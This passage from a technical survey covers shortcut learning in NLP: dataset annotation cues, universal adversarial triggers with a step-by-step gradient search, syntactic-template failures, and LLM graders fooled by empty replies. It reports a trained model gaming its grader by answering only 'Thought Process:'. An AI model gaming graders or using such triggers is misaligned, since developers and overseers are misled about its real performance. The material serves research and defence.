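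Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had developed habits. To write something true, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write something false, they added "nobody" or "never", or described people as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Cats were also common in the false sentences, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of a true hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors".

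A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, although the task is to judge how the hypothesis relates to a premise. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, the same kind of classifier scored about 53%.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that were given both sentences, scoring them separately on the examples this classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that it relied on the cues, but 72.7% is far above chance, so it had learned something else as well. Deleting the easy examples would create new cues. For example, if someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

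*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) describes a more extreme case. In the task, a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The connecting statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

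BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training, reached 77% accuracy in the best of twenty runs. People without training averaged 80%. But BERT also reached 71% when it saw only the two candidate statements, without the claim and reason they were meant to connect. The strongest single cue was the word "not". It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of the examples, and choosing that statement was right in 61% of those cases.

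Niven and Kao removed this advantage by adding a mirrored copy of each example, in which they negated the claim and swapped the correct answer. A model that looks only at the two statements gives the same answer to both copies, so it gets exactly one of them right. BERT's best score fell to 53%. This drop is stronger evidence of shortcut learning than the count of "not". That count gave the right answer only 52% of the time on the original test set, so it cannot explain BERT's score there by itself, and BERT must have combined it with many weaker cues.

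### Attacks that rediscover the cues

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, approached the same data from the attacker's side. They looked for a *universal trigger*, a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong answer whatever text it is attached to. In symbols, they minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde y,\,f(t_{adv};t))\big],$$

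where $t$ is a text from the dataset, $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $f$ is the model, $\tilde y$ is the answer the attacker wants and $L$ is the loss. PGD can nudge a pixel, but a word has to be replaced by another whole word. The search therefore works as follows:

1. Start with a filler such as "the", attached to every text in a batch.
2. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the list of numbers $e$ that represents the filler inside the model.
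3. For every word in the vocabulary, with numbers $e'$, estimate how much the swap would change the loss, using $(e'-e)^\top\nabla_e L$.
4. Swap in the best word, and repeat with a new batch.

This procedure does not use word counts or annotators' habits. On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues placed a single word before the hypothesis. They used two networks to search for the word and held out a third to test transfer. The table gives the accuracy of each.

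| Correct label | Word added | First network | Second network | Network kept aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | – | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | – | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

To compare the triggers with the known cues, they ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its *pointwise mutual information* with each label,

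$$\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})},$$

which is high when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked first of all words for contradiction. The paper lists ten triggers for each label, and 23 of the 30 are above the 95th percentile. Wallace and colleagues also reversed the test by taking words straight from the ranking. Adding "tv", a sign of contradiction, lowered the second network's accuracy on entailed hypotheses to 1.45%.

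The exceptions also fit the pattern. Five of the seven low-ranked words, including "conspicuous" and "environments", are triggers meant to push answers toward entailment, which the attack mostly failed to do. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this overlap because it can't match every premise.

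However, these are hardly adversarial examples in the strict sense. "Nobody two dogs are running" is not grammatical, and a reader trying to interpret it might well choose "contradiction". The word "tv" is a better example because it doesn't negate anything.

Outside SNLI, the match between triggers and cues is weaker or untested. Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would make networks that answer questions about a paragraph choose an answer planted in it. On "where" questions, the planted answer "new york" succeeded 16.9% of the time by itself and 46.7% of the time with the words the search found. With words that often occur near real answers, it succeeded only 19.9% of the time, so simple word associations don't explain this trigger. Part of the explanation may be that the networks picked any answer of the right type, since the trigger always worked when the researchers cut each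 question down to the word "where".

For film reviews, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues excluded obvious opinion words from the search but did not check whether these three words predict negative reviews in the training data. For a network that reads characters, the string "u^{b" lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%, and it is hard to see what habit of reviewers that string would reflect. A trigger for GPT-2, an early text generator, was also nonsense. Such strings could be the text equivalent of perturbations that exploit a network's blind spots, although the GPT-2 trigger also worked on a larger version of the same model.

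### From a correlation to a cause

A word can predict the label in the training data without the model having learned to use it. *UNMASK*, a program that Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe in *UNMASK*, separates the two. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test that a computer can run, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation.
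2. The program keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. "She never went outside" might become "She stayed indoors the whole time". The pattern's own test confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the label.
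5. The program measures how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts.

On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical stage, including negation and several forms of word overlap. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it, so counting words alone would have wrongly suggested that they did.

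On film reviews, the program found many predictive words, but none passed the last stage. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this. A word like "excellent" predicts a positive review because it expresses the opinion. An edit that replaces the word but keeps the opinion has to express it in some other way, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

An edit that keeps the correct label but moves the classifier far enough towards a different answer is also a textual attack. For this kind of cue, testing for a shortcut and testing for brittleness are nearly the same experiment. But the program starts from patterns that someone can write down, so it would miss a weakness like "u^{b". When several patterns occur in one example, the program removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. In a sample of 100 edits that the program had accepted, 6 did not keep the correct label.

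Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain the classifiers. BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. Running a trigger search on the retrained classifiers would show whether they had also become less vulnerable to triggers.

### Sentence structure as a cue

A cue can also be a grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In their best-known example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template as "Where is Paris located?"

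For a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own template. They then asked for the same facts using either the original template or one from another subject area. The table gives accuracy for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

| Wording | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
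| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the right type | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

When a question about the same fact used a template from another area, accuracy fell by more than half, both with the training wording and with synonyms. The change preserved the meaning, but the model failed because of a link between templates and areas that Shaib and colleagues had put into the training data. Planting that link is the closest textual equivalent of planting a faint pattern in photographs. The "clouded" example is less typical than its fame suggests, since the trained model rarely gave the right answer to random words. The row for opposite meanings is better evidence that sentence structure can outweigh meaning.

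Shaib and colleagues' results for finished commercial models are much less certain. GPT-4o's accuracy on reworded questions about the sentiment of short messages was 69% with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones. They don't know whether GPT-4o saw that dataset in training, and they call the result speculative. They also counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model will usually do better on a rewording of a question it got right than on a rewording of one it got wrong, so some of this gap would appear even without a link between structure and subject. They report that such links can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

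### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often train a language model on grades that another model gives its answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this method when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had started to answer 94% of questions with only "Thought Process:". The grader accepted about 90% of the model's empty replies, even though it was given the correct answers.

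Zhao and colleagues then gave graders ten replies that contained no answer, such as the word "Solution", a colon or a blank space, for questions from five collections. The table shows how often each grader accepted these replies as correct, on average and for the worst combination of reply and collection.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
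| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty replies added to the training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the content of the answer disappears and the grader's verdict stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues found this kind of failure in image networks and called it excessive invariance. The graders' error looks like a shortcut, since real solutions often begin with such phrases, but nobody has traced it to the graders' training data the way Wallace and colleagues did for SNLI.

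A blank space is a weak cue, and another result points to a different cause. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the reply and the correct answer. Perhaps a large model that is given the question solves it and then grades its own solution. On a set of general reasoning questions, though, removing the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

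The last rows of the table show the effect of a remedy. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences with no solution, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The grader trained on this mix rejected nearly all the empty replies, none of which it had seen in training, and agreed with human graders about as well as before. But most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples.

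Graders can also be insensitive to what a full answer says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) adapted the missing-premise experiment and found that a classifier could partly predict a grader's verdicts from the marking criterion without seeing the answer. This need not be a shortcut, because some criteria are harder to meet. In a better test, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy each criterion and another meant to violate it. The grader changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Both models were small, and some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

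Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found the opposite failure by keeping the answers fixed and changing their labels. They labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the dates. On explanations of factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. A recent date might be a fair reason to trust a factual answer, but it is a poor reason to prefer a story. On creative writing, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Neither model mentioned the dates when explaining its choices.

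Some automatic graders are harder to sway. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a system that scores people's written responses. Padding a response with a restatement of the scenario had almost no effect on its score, and repeating the whole response slightly lowered it. Adding stock phrases raised the score by only 0.16 standard deviations.
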